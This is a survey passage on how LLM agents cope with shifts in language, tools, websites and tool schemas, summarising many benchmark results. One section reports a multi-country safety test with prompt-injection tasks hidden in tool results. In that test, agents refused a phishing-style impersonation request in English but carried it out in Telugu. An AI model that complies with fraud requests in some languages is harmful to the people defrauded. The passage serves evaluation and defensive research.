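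### Misunderstandings, English-only tools and strict scoring

Luo and colleagues tried to separate failures to understand a request from failures at the tool interface. They tested 13 models on requests translated into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, keeping the tools in English. They translated the whole request in one version and left the correct argument values in English in another. If an error disappears in the second version, the model probably understood the request but used the wrong language for a value.

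Translating the requests completely caused many more errors, mostly values with the right meaning in the wrong language. When the values were left in English, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B made fewer errors, and some models did at least as well as on the English requests. This comparison may overstate the models' understanding because the values are often the most informative words. For example, a model can guess a lot about a weather request in Hindi from "New York" and "7".

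Wrong-language values were most common in Chinese and least common in Igbo. The models copied fewer words from Igbo requests, but they misunderstood more of those requests. An instruction about the language of the values might therefore help a Chinese speaker more than an Igbo speaker. Luo and colleagues tested such instructions, as well as translating the request beforehand or the values afterward. These methods removed many errors but did not bring performance fully up to the English level.

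Strict scoring also causes failures. The benchmark requires each value to match an accepted string exactly, so even paraphrasing the requests in English raised error rates substantially. If a paraphrase replaces "New York" with "NYC", for example, a real weather service might accept the new value while the scorer rejects it. Running the call would show which failures come from the scoring, because in those cases the tool would still do what the user wanted.

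MASSIVE-Agents, a 2025 benchmark by Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, covers far more languages, with about 900 requests in each of 52. Accuracy was 57% in English, 34% on average and 7% in Amharic. Language explains only part of the difficulty, since many English calls also failed. The benchmark compares the structure of each call with a reference, so the overall score alone doesn't show how many of the Amharic calls would have worked.

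Other benchmarks change more than the request. In one experiment, *SEATauBench* (2026) tests agents with tool descriptions in English only, then adds Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese in turn, with three tools in each. The average success rate fell from 68% to 55%, with most of the drop after the first new language. The number of English descriptions falls as the number of languages rises, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. *MAPS* (2025) translates four existing agent benchmarks covering general assistance, software repair, mathematics and security. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) goes beyond translated tests by using 3,571 real interfaces and tasks from 40 countries.

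### The safety institutes' joint test

Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from eight countries and the European Commission tested whether agents behave safely in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes an earlier exercise with 6,000 newly translated prompts.

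The new test has 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools per language, and covers fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In 93 tasks, the user asks for something harmful, and the agent passes only if it refuses. In 38, the user's request is harmless but a tool returns text with a malicious instruction, which the agent must not carry out. The other 25 tasks are harmless but vague or risky, and the agent passes if it completes the task safely or asks for clarification.

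The testers ran two anonymous models once on each task. Model A is larger and closed, and model B is smaller and open. The table gives the human-judged pass rates for the languages with clear overall figures.

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Swahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |

With 156 tasks, the difference of about six points between English and Swahili for model A could easily be due to chance. The evidence of a gap is stronger for Korean, because the testers compared the same tasks in both languages. Across both models, 50 attempts passed in English and failed in Korean, while only nine did the reverse.

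A lower pass rate may reflect an agent's inability to do the task rather than a greater willingness to do harm. Model A could not use the tools properly in about 14% of privacy tasks in Telugu, compared with 1.3% in English. Inability can also raise the score. Malicious instructions hidden in tool results succeeded less often in Farsi, but the Canadian testers suspected that the models were merely worse at following Farsi instructions. They expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved. Korea's testers recommended reporting refusals separately.

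Other failures look like gaps in safety training. One task asked the agent to pose as a Kenyan phone company and send a customer a link for changing a mobile payment PIN. Both models refused in English but complied in Telugu.

The language of the replies was a separate problem. Model A nearly always replied in the language of the task, but Model B did so for 91% of French tasks, 74% of Swahili tasks and only about half of Telugu tasks.

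#### Translating the tools

The testers found the requests fairly easy to translate but the tools much harder. They sometimes translated a name in the request but not in the tool, and they could not test every translated tool, so some failures came from the test itself. The testers also tried to follow local programming practice, which varies. For example, the Farsi and Telugu teams left tool names and descriptions in English, so the size of the language change differed between languages.

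Exact matching of names caused further errors. The Telugu team wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the requests and the tools, but the models sometimes converted them back to Roman letters, and the tools then found no match. In a Hindi task, one agent failed because it translated the names into English, while another kept them unchanged and succeeded. The Hindi team suggested looser matching, which would help with spelling but could also hide mistakes about which person the user meant.

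#### Judging the results

Two other language models graded the same attempts. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% of pass or fail decisions and the other on about 28%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The automatic judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators.

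Such errors can reverse a comparison between languages. On the 38 tasks with hidden malicious instructions, Japan's annotators passed one agent on 25 tasks in English and 22 in Japanese. An automatic judge passed it on only 10 in English and 11 in Japanese. The judge's errors are several times larger than the differences between languages, so its scores can't reliably measure those differences.

The Canadian testers also tried Granite Guardian, a small model that flags harmful requests, as an extra safeguard. It flagged 99% of the Telugu fraud requests and 96.5% of the sensitive-information requests. The testers call this promising, but 50 of the 79 sensitive-information tasks begin with a harmless request from the user. If the 96.5% covers all 79, the filter flagged nearly all the harmless requests too, and a shop using it would turn away many ordinary customers.

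## Tools, databases and websites held out of training

A held-out test for agents uses tools, databases or websites that were not in the training data, whereas most of the tests so far change the user's request. Suppose the online shop starts selling gift cards and gives its agent a new tool, `issue_gift_card`. The agent has no past examples to imitate, so it must work out from the tool schema what the tool does and which arguments it needs. This is a bigger change than renaming or updating `modify_order`, because the action is new.

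Tests with held-out tools often have three levels, in order of expected difficulty: new requests for a known tool, new tools of a familiar kind, and tools of an unfamiliar kind. If unfamiliarity causes the failures, scores should fall from each level to the next. On ToolBench they don't follow that order, and on Mind2Web they fall only from the first level to the second.

### Questions about unseen databases

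Testing on databases held out of training is older than language model agents. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) did this for systems that translate questions, such as how many cars have more than four cylinders, into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Most earlier datasets used a single database for both training and testing, with several wordings of each query, so a system could do well by memorizing queries and choosing among them.

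Spider has 10,181 questions about 200 databases. Yu and colleagues added some older data and divided the result in two ways. The example split assigns questions at random (8,659 for training, 1,034 for development and 2,147 for testing), so the same database can appear in training and test. The database split assigns whole databases, with 146 for training, 20 for development and 40 for testing. In both splits, the system receives the names of the tables and columns along with the question.

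All five systems did worse on the database split than on the example split. TypeSQL, the best system on the example split, fell from 33.0% to 8.2%, while SQLNet fell only from 18.3% to 12.4% and became the best. TypeSQL's score for choosing which columns to return dropped from 77.3 to 36.4, but its score for SQL keywords dropped only from 78.4 to 66.2. TypeSQL had learned a good deal about the query language, but much less about matching a question to unfamiliar columns. The 40 test databases may also be harder than average, though this would not easily explain why TypeSQL lost about four times as many points as SQLNet.

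Yu and colleagues made unfamiliar schemas easier to read by replacing abbreviated column names such as `stu_id` with ordinary words, so real databases could be even harder.

### Unseen services in a conversation

*Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019) applied the design to virtual assistants. In its Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, each service, such as a bank or an airline, has a schema that describes its functions and its "slots", which correspond to a tool's arguments. After each user message, the system must give the current value of every slot. One flight service has a slot for the number of stops and another has a yes-or-no slot for direct flights, so a request for a direct flight requires a different value in each.

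The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset has 45 simulated services in 20 domains. The training set covers 26 of the services in over 16,000 conversations, and 77% of the turns in the test set involve at least one service missing from the training set. The main score, joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns in which the system gets every slot right. *Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking Task at DSTC8* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a competition on the dataset, in which 25 teams took part. The table shows four of the systems.

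| System | Seen services | Unseen services | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.3% | 20.0% | 21.3 |
| Team 9 (winner) | 92.4% | 84.6% | 7.8 |
| Team 10 | 92.0% | 61.9% | 30.1 |
| Team 16 | 52.9% | 54.5% | −1.6 |

Team 10 almost matched the winner on seen services but scored 23 points lower on unseen ones, so a test with only seen services would not have shown the difference. Team 16's system did equally well on seen and unseen services, but it was mediocre on both.

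Rastogi and colleagues attribute the baseline's lower accuracy on unseen services mainly to slot values, because those services involve many more values that are absent from the training data. The services also differ in difficulty. In the alarm domain, which is not in the training set, the baseline had a joint score of 57.7%, its second highest among 18 domains. Yet it averaged 1.8% on alarm slots that had a value. The high joint score probably comes from turns in which the user has not yet specified anything, so an empty answer is correct.

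Researchers still use the dataset. *PyTOD* (2025) reports separate scores for seen and unseen services. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) connects the approach with the current standard for describing tools to models.

### ToolBench's three levels

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built a much larger test, ToolBench, from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs (interfaces through which programs use a service). They collected 16,464 APIs from 3,451 tools in 49 categories, such as sports and finance. ChatGPT wrote requests for these APIs and searched for sequences of calls that fulfilled the requests. Qin and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 126,486 of these solutions to make ToolLLaMA.

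The test has three levels: new instructions for tools in the training data, new tools from familiar categories, and tools from new categories. Qin and colleagues used all three levels for tasks with a single tool, but only the first and third for tasks that combine several tools from one category. Each of these five sets has 200 tasks. A sixth set has 100 tasks with new instructions for tools from different categories. ChatGPT judged whether each attempt passed. In the results below, the models could abandon a failing sequence of calls and try another.

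| Test set | ToolLLaMA | ChatGPT | ToolLLaMA with retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, new instructions | 57.0% | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| One tool, new tools | 61.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% |
| One tool, new categories | 62.0% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Several tools, new instructions | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.5% |
| Several tools, new categories | 77.0% | 71.5% | 68.5% |

In the single-tool tasks, ToolLLaMA's pass rate rises by five points where we would expect a fall from the test design. The rise could be chance, since the standard error of the difference is also about five points. The sets with new tools and categories may also be easier than the set with new instructions, because ChatGPT did better on them too, and Qin and colleagues did not fine-tune it on the training tools. ToolLLaMA does no worse relative to ChatGPT as the tools become less familiar.

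In the first two columns, the models received the relevant APIs with each request, so those scores don't measure whether an agent can find the right API. In the last column, a separate model (the retriever) had to find five suitable APIs among more than 16,000. Qin and colleagues emphasize that retrieval slightly improved the average pass rate, but it lowered the pass rate in new categories. In tasks with several tools, the score with retrieval was 13 points lower for new categories than for new instructions. On part of APIBench, a separate benchmark of machine learning APIs, ToolLLaMA got 88.8% of calls right when given the correct API and 16.8% when its retriever had to find it. An agent may therefore be able to use an unfamiliar tool but fail to find it. This matters less to the shop, whose agent has few enough tools to read all their schemas.

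The held-out tools were excluded only from fine-tuning. RapidAPI is public, so Llama 2's pretraining data may have included descriptions of many of them. ChatGPT also wrote the requests in both the training and test data, so the two sets are similar in style. The shop's private gift card tool would be a stricter test on both counts.

### Broken tools and an unreliable judge

The ToolBench scores soon became hard to reproduce. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with new instructions for single tools. ToolLLaMA's pass rate was 34.0%, compared with 57.0% originally, while ChatGPT's barely changed, from 54.5% to 53.2%.

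When Guo and colleagues sent a trial call to every API, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. About a quarter of all calls failed because the benchmark had processed the documentation incorrectly, which they fixed. Another 30% failed for other reasons, such as a missing service, a changed parameter or a lack of authorization. The 44.4% success rate therefore understates how stable the live services were.

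The other problem was ToolBench's judge. It first classifies each task as solvable or unsolvable with the available tools, and an agent that gives up on an unsolvable task passes. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the same 200 tasks six times, three with a single line of reasoning and three with the search that can back up and try again.

| Result over three runs | Single line of reasoning | With search |
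|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged solvable, out of 200 | 151–168 | 116–132 |
| Answers judged to solve the task, out of 200 | 16–20 | 17–22 |
| Pass rate | 31.5–37.5% | 46.5–55.0% |

The tasks were identical, so the numbers in the first row should all be the same. Most of the apparent benefit of search came from the judge declaring more tasks unsolvable. When people checked samples of its decisions, this judge was right about solvability 65% of the time and about answers 68% of the time. Qin and colleagues had reported 87.1% agreement with human annotators on passes.

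The rules may also explain why pass rates were higher on tasks with several tools than on tasks with one, since an agent could pass an unsolvable task by giving up. Guo and colleagues later classified only 106 and 124 of the 200 tasks in the two multi-tool sets as solvable, compared with 153 to 163 in the single-tool sets.

StableToolBench replaces both the live tools and the judge:

1. Three language models decide in advance which tasks are solvable. The benchmark keeps 765 of the original 1,100.
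2. When an agent calls an API, a server looks for the same call, with the same arguments, in a store of about 165,000 earlier responses.
3. If the call is not there, the server tries the real API.
4. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a plausible response from the API's documentation and up to five real examples.
5. The server saves the response, so that the next agent to make the same call gets the same result.
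6. GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the agent's final answer solves the task.

Guo and colleagues tested this system by disabling half of the working tools. The scores stayed about the same. GPT-4 with search, for instance, scored 69.7% before and 69.9% after. The new judge is better than the old one, but it was correct on only 80% of the solvability decisions and 74% of the answers. People checked only 50 answers, so its lead over the old judge on those is three answers.

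Simulating tools keeps a benchmark stable but makes it less realistic. A simulated weather service makes up a plausible temperature, so a pass shows that the agent used the service properly, not that the user got the right forecast. The simulator also works from the tool's documentation, so if the real tool behaves differently, an agent that relies on the documentation could pass the simulated test and fail in use.

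The table gives the new scores on solvable single-tool tasks, with search.

| Test set | Tasks | ToolLLaMA | GPT-3.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | 163 | 44.5% | 60.3% | 15.8 |
| New tools | 158 | 48.9% | 67.1% | 18.2 |
| New categories | 153 | 49.6% | 66.2% | 16.6 |

ToolLLaMA now trails the OpenAI model by about as much on familiar tools as on new ones. This weakens the original claim that ToolLLaMA performs about as well as ChatGPT more than it weakens the finding that new tools cause no extra loss.

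These models are long out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) extends the simulation to over 7,000 real APIs and adds a score for whether the final answer meets the user's request. A small model trained to assign this score agreed with human annotators 88.3% of the time. *ParaTool* (2026) uses StableToolBench to test a method for storing tool descriptions in a model's parameters instead of its prompt.

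### New tasks, sites and domains on the web

A website has no tool schema, so an agent has to infer from the page what each button or menu does. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks on 137 popular websites, with the sequence of actions people took to complete each one. The agent sees a saved copy of the page and must choose an element and an operation, such as clicking or typing. It is scored on each step separately and always starts from the correct history, so an early mistake does not affect later steps.

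Mind2Web has 1,009 training tasks. For the hardest test set, Deng and colleagues held out two broad domains, information and services. The best model was Flan-T5 XL, which they fine-tuned on the training set. They prompted the GPT models without fine-tuning them, and tested GPT-4 on just 50 tasks per test set to save money.

| Test set | Tasks | Flan-T5 XL, steps | GPT-3.5, steps | GPT-4, steps | Flan-T5 XL, whole tasks |
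|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task, known site | 252 | 52.0% | 17.4% | 36.2% | 5.2% |
| New site, known domain | 177 | 38.9% | 16.2% | 30.1% | 5.1% |
| New domain | 912 | 39.6% | 18.6% | 26.4% | 2.9% |

Flan-T5's step score falls by 13 points on new sites, but no further when the domain is also new. Deng and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is the variety of site designs rather than the subject matter. Buying a ticket and booking a doctor's appointment may involve similar operations, while two ticket sites can have quite different menus.

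GPT-3.5 scored about the same on all three sets, which suggests that they are similarly difficult and that Flan-T5 lost points because it had trained on the known sites. But GPT-3.5's scores are so low that they could hide a difference in difficulty, and GPT-4's scores did fall. The known-site score may also be inflated. *AdaptAgent* (2024) reports that many of the known-site test tasks, which are meant to be new, overlap substantially with training tasks on the same site. It proposes a new split that keeps similar tasks out of the test set. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore come from this overlap rather than from unfamiliar sites.

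The whole-task scores are harder to interpret because the agent has more chances to make a mistake in longer tasks, like the longer chains in Atom-Task. If a new domain has longer tasks, the whole-task score will fall even if the agent handles each page equally well.

Using saved pages avoids ToolBench's problem of disappearing services, but an agent fails if it takes a valid route that the annotator did not record. Deng and colleagues accept equivalent elements on the same page, but *ScribeAgent* (2024) found that the scoring still rejected some choices that would have had the same effect, such as clicking a different button to reach the next page.

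*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on the live web with 300 tasks on 136 sites. Human judges gave the agents much lower success rates than developers had reported on WebVoyager, another web benchmark. The drop shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of test, but it is not a generalization gap, because the two benchmarks use different tasks.

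The best score on Online-Mind2Web in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 42.3%, for GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% with SeeAct and 40.0% with another harness, Browser-Use, but on 300 tasks that difference could be chance. Its run cost $246 with SeeAct and $1,577 with Browser-Use. Developers have since replaced these models. The scores are also weak evidence of how agents perform on unseen sites, because Online-Mind2Web has no training set and outsiders don't know which of its popular sites the models were trained on.

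### Agents trained in one environment

Developers now often train agents by reinforcement learning in simulated environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether training in one environment improves performance in others. They used five environments: an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a Minecraft-like game (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. The table shows the changes for the 7B model in percentage points.

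| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other four | Range in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | −2.4 to +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | −9.8 to +18.5 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | +1.0 to +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 to +5.9 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 to +5.6 |

Training helped far more in the environment where it took place than in the other four. As in Liang and colleagues' math experiment, the test tasks stay the same while the training changes, which avoids a weakness of ToolBench and Mind2Web. But all five environments are public and older than Qwen2.5, so they may not be entirely new to the model.

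Large gains and losses partly cancel out in the averages. Training in BabyAI reduced the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, but training in SearchQA raised it to 47.1. Xi and colleagues link such differences to the background knowledge that an environment requires and to the form of its observations and actions. BabyAI, for example, is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step, so an agent trained there might depend on the list. But the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so that dependence cannot be the whole explanation.

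Models generalized much better to harder tasks in a familiar environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training in several environments, in sequence or together, also worked well, with little loss of what the models had learned earlier. For the shop, training on simple gift card requests would therefore probably help more with complicated ones than the same amount of training on unrelated tools.

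## The same tools described by a different schema

When the shop adds `issue_gift_card`, its agent can fail because the action is new or because the schema is unfamiliar. Equivalent-schema tests remove the first cause by rewriting the schema while keeping the same actions, tasks and scoring rule. The reference score comes from the tools' original schema, and the shifted score comes from the rewritten one.

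### One change of address under five schemas

Suppose a customer wants order 4417 sent to 12 Hill Road. The table shows the correct call under five schemas.

| Schema | Correct call |
|---|---|
| Native | `modify_order(order_id: "4417", address: "12 Hill Road")` |
| Renamed | `orders.update(order_id: "4417", address: "12 Hill Road")` |
| Merged, flat | `execute(operation: "modify_order", modify_order::order_id: "4417", modify_order::address: "12 Hill Road")` |
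| Merged, nested | `execute(operation: "modify_order", arguments: {order_id: "4417", address: "12 Hill Road"})` |
| Merged, union | `execute(modify_order: {order_id: "4417", address: "12 Hill Road"})` |

In the merged schemas, one tool called `execute` replaces all the shop's tools. The flat version has a separate field for every argument of every operation, so its schema can be long even though each call uses only a few fields. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar series for the household tasks of ALFWorld. It renames 13 tools and then merges them into five. For example, `NavigateTo`, `OpenContainer` and `CloseContainer` become actions of a single tool, `ReceptacleControl`. A call in the old form fails even if it requests the right operation.

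Researchers disagree about how much a schema rewrite may change. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, count a change as semantics-preserving if the tool that solves the task is still available and still solves it. This definition allows extra tools in the list, whereas strictly equivalent schemas offer exactly the same actions.

### Paraphrases, columns and shuffled names

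The first tests of this kind used the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, in which a system fills in the arguments of services such as banks and airlines. Lee, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *SGD-X* that 71% of the function names and 65% of the argument names in the dataset's "unseen" services also occurred in the training schemas. Good scores on unseen services could therefore depend partly on familiar names.

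Lee and colleagues had more than 400 crowd workers write new names and descriptions. Workers usually saw only the description when writing a name and only the name when writing a description, so they could not copy the original wording. The researchers checked the results and sorted them by distance from the original, using character edits for names and shared words for descriptions. Each schema has five variants, ranging from the closest paraphrases in the first to the most distant in the fifth.

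Two systems trained on the original schemas did worse on the variants. T5DST fell from 72.6% to an average of 64.0%, and SGP-DST fell from 60.5% to 49.9%. The losses tended to grow as the variants differed more from the original schemas, and on the worst variants the relative drops reached 19% for T5DST and 28% for SGP-DST. SGP-DST had a larger relative drop on services from its training data (24%) than on unseen ones (14%), probably because it had learned the exact wording of the schemas it was trained on.

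Lee and colleagues also proposed a measure of how much a system's results vary between variants:

schema sensitivity = average over all turns of (standard deviation of the turn's five scores ÷ their mean)

Dividing by the mean makes this measure depend heavily on accuracy, although they describe it as independent of whether the predictions are correct. A turn contributes 0.56 if the system gets it right under four variants and wrong under one, but 2.24 if the system gets it right under one and wrong under four, even though a single variant differs from the rest in both cases. T5DST's lower sensitivity (40.4, compared with 51.9 for SGP-DST, both multiplied by 100) therefore partly reflects its higher accuracy.

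*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rewrote the databases of Spider, a test of translating questions into SQL, and adjusted the correct queries to match. It scored the answers to each question before and after the change. The table shows the results for PICARD, the best system on Spider at the time.

| Change to a column | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | `country` becomes `nation` | 73.0% | 56.5% |
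| Abbreviation | `ranking-points` becomes `rank-pts` | 74.9% | 64.7% |
| Equivalent content | `fullname` becomes `firstname` and `lastname` | 88.7% | 43.7% |

The second row shows that Spider's creators made the test easier by replacing abbreviated column names with ordinary words. Chang and colleagues kept only questions whose query uses a changed column, so the drop across all questions would be smaller.

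The third change causes by far the largest loss, but it alters more than the wording. The database holds much the same information, but the correct query can be harder to write. A query for people's names now needs two columns instead of one, and if a column of birth years replaces one of ages, the system has to do a subtraction.

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) changed the names of tools and arguments in more damaging ways. It started with 105 requests and created several levels of noise. The table shows how often GPT-4 and people chose the right tool.

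| Change | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 88.6% |
| Typing errors in names | 77.1% | 88.6% |
| Reversed or random names | 84.3% | 88.6% |
| Shuffled names or an extra required argument | 60.0% | 85.7% |

GPT-4, now long out of date, did no worse with meaningless tool names than with the originals. Its large drop in accuracy came at the level where half of the cases shuffle the tools' names, so that a tool called `cancel_order` might have the description of `modify_order`. The other half mainly add a required argument, and Ye and colleagues found that changes to arguments had little effect on the choice of tool. If GPT-4 still chose correctly in about 80% of that half, it must have done so in only about 40% of the cases with shuffled names.

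Replacing tool names with meaningless ones and shuffling them among the tools test different abilities, even though both change only the names. An agent given meaningless names has to rely on the tool descriptions. Shuffled names contradict the descriptions, and the benchmark treats the descriptions as correct. An agent that goes by the name instead may still have understood the request.

### Nine ways to rewrite a schema

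Liu and colleagues, whose *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* appeared in September 2026, made equivalence something a program can check. Their main test has 168 operations in 12 domains, such as home heating, calendars and robot vacuums, and 2,748 requests that each require one to six actions. They check a rewritten schema as follows:

1. Each request comes with a reference solution, written as a list of native actions, such as setting the upstairs thermostat to heat at 21 degrees.
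2. A program translates the solution into calls under the new schema.
3. A decoder translates those calls back into native actions and runs them.
4. The schema passes only if the decoded actions and the final state match the reference solution.

About 50,000 such checks revealed three programming errors before the models were tested and none afterward. The checks cover the reference solutions, not every call an agent could make.

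An agent's attempt succeeds if its decoded calls carry out exactly the right actions. If a call does not fit the current schema, the environment rejects it with an error message and the agent can try again.

Liu and colleagues used nine kinds of rewrite, which they call operators:

| What changes | Operators |
|---|---|
| Grouping of tools | Merge several tools, or split one by the values of an argument |
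| Form of a single tool | Nest arguments, rename tools, remove descriptions, reorder arguments |
| Number of steps | Use a transaction, look up a reference first, look up the schema first |

Each operator can be applied in several ways, which gave 31 rewrites besides the native schema. Nine open models were tested with all 32 schemas, and two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, were tested with 13.

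Success ranged from complete failure to 97%. That range covers all the models and schemas together, but the effect on one model can be nearly as large. Gemma 4 12B scored 79% with the native schema and zero when each domain's tools were merged in the flat form. For the nine open models, Liu and colleagues report a median loss of 19 points from this change, although the individual scores in their appendix give 17. The median conceals how differently the models respond, as these four show:

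| Model | Native score | Flat merge | Nested merge | Union merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |

No merged form works reliably for all four. Qwen3.5-27B handles merged tools almost perfectly in the flat form but poorly in the nested form, so a developer who tested only one form would misjudge how well it handles merged tools in general.

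Much of the loss from flat merging occurred because the models failed to write calls in the new form. They typically called a tool by its native name instead of putting that name in the `operation` argument. Liu and colleagues reran the test, executing malformed calls whenever the decoder could identify the intended action. This recovered 69 of the 70 points that Qwen3-30B-A3B had lost, and 38 of Qwen3-4B's 41. If the shop's agent called `modify_order` directly, the harness could translate that into the right call to `execute` without any change to the model.

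Changes to the form of a single tool lowered scores much less. Nesting arguments, removing descriptions and reordering arguments each changed the nine open models' scores by at most four points. Replacing names with meaningless codes cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 54% to 27%, but lowered the other models' scores by no more than three points. Most models could evidently identify a tool from either its name or its description.

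Schema changes that add steps were usually the hardest. Under the transaction schema, setting a thermostat takes five calls: one to open the transaction, three to enter the zone, mode and temperature, and one to confirm. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 77% to 28% with transactions, and to 7% when it had to look up the schema first. These schemas lead to the same final states as the native one but give the model more chances to make a mistake. Qwen2.5-32B, however, scored 77% with transactions, about the same as without them.

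#### The closed models

Both closed models scored 32 points lower on their worst schema than on their best. They did worst on two schemas that show all 168 operations at once, whereas the native schema shows only the 13 to 18 in the relevant domain. One of the two also adds a prefix to every tool name. A control experiment on Qwen3-4B suggests that the prefix is harmless. The model scored 77% on the native schema, 71% on the full list without prefixes, and 70% on the full list with them.

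Some of the closed models' loss may therefore come from having more tools to choose from. A schema that adds operations from other domains is not strictly equivalent to the native one, even if every reference solution decodes correctly.

#### Four existing benchmarks

Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks, including the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Qwen3.5-27B fell from 73% to 6% on BFCL when the benchmark's tools were merged in the flat form, though the same form had lowered its score by only one point on the main test. The tools and tasks differed from those in the main test, and so did the harness, which dropped invalid calls without an error message or another try. An agent's robustness to a new schema can therefore depend heavily on whether the harness lets it recover from invalid calls.

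Short tests of whether a model could follow a schema on isolated instructions predicted the results only moderately well. The best of these tests produced a ranking of the schemas that had an average correlation of 0.57 with the ranking from the full test, compared with 0.81 for a sample of about 100 real tasks. Before the shop merges its tools, it could try each candidate schema on 100 recent customer requests.

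### What training repaired

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce Qwen3-4B's losses with a one-sentence instruction on how to write calls under the new schema, and with training. The training used 2,000 requests, with either the native schema alone or a mixture of seven schemas that included all four in the table. The last four columns show the change from the untrained score in percentage points.

| Schema | Untrained | Instruction | Reinforcement learning, native only | Reinforcement learning, mixture | Fine-tuning, mixture |
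|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77% | – | +5 | +4 | −8 |
| Flat merge | 36% | +28 | +11 | +43 | +34 |
| Transaction | 28% | +6 | +2 | +34 | +23 |
| Schema lookup | 7% | +45 | +6 | +68 | +67 |

Practice with the native schema barely helped with transactions and schema lookup. The mixture helped a lot, and with reinforcement learning it did not lower the native score. The instruction required almost no extra resources and achieved about two thirds of the best result on two of the three difficult schemas.

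In a separate fine-tuning experiment, the average score rose by 14.6 points on the schemas used in training and by 8.8 on new combinations of the same schema-change operators, but fell by 2.4 on operators absent from training. On the four existing benchmarks, reinforcement learning with the mixture raised scores by an average of 3 points for schemas in the mixture and 0.3 for the others. Liu and colleagues conclude that training improves performance on particular schemas without making the model robust to schema changes in general.

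### Why one extra tool did most of the damage

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, studied smaller changes of the sort that accumulate while an agent is in use. They write a tool's interface as

I = (d, s, C)

where d is the description, s is the schema of the arguments, and C is the list of candidate tools that the model sees. A change to the interface is then a sequence of three edits:

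Δ = δ_C ∘ δ_s ∘ δ_d

The first edit, δ_d, changes only the description, for instance by adding an outdated example with old argument names. The second, δ_s, renames or reorders the arguments. The third, δ_C, adds distractors, unnecessary tools whose descriptions overlap with the right tool's. Applying the edits one at a time shows which ones lower performance.

The researchers mainly tested Qwen3.5-9B, using 200 examples from BFCL and 300 from DICE-BENCH, in which the details needed for a call are scattered through a conversation among several people. The table shows how each edit affected results on DICE-BENCH.

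| Edit | Original interface | Changed interface | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 76.0% | 74.7% | 1.3 |
| Arguments | 76.7% | 76.0% | 0.7 |
| Candidate list | 75.7% | 71.0% | 4.7 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 5.0 |

The original score varied by a point between runs, so the losses from the first two edits could be due to chance. Adding one distractor accounts for nearly all of the combined loss, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the growth of their tool lists more closely than small changes in wording.

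The test's design makes that conclusion less general. Every DICE-BENCH example in the sample originally came with one tool, so the model had to choose between tools only after the distractor was added. Going from one tool to two may be quite different from going from 20 to 21, which is closer to what the shop does when it adds gift cards. The edits also renamed arguments but never tools.

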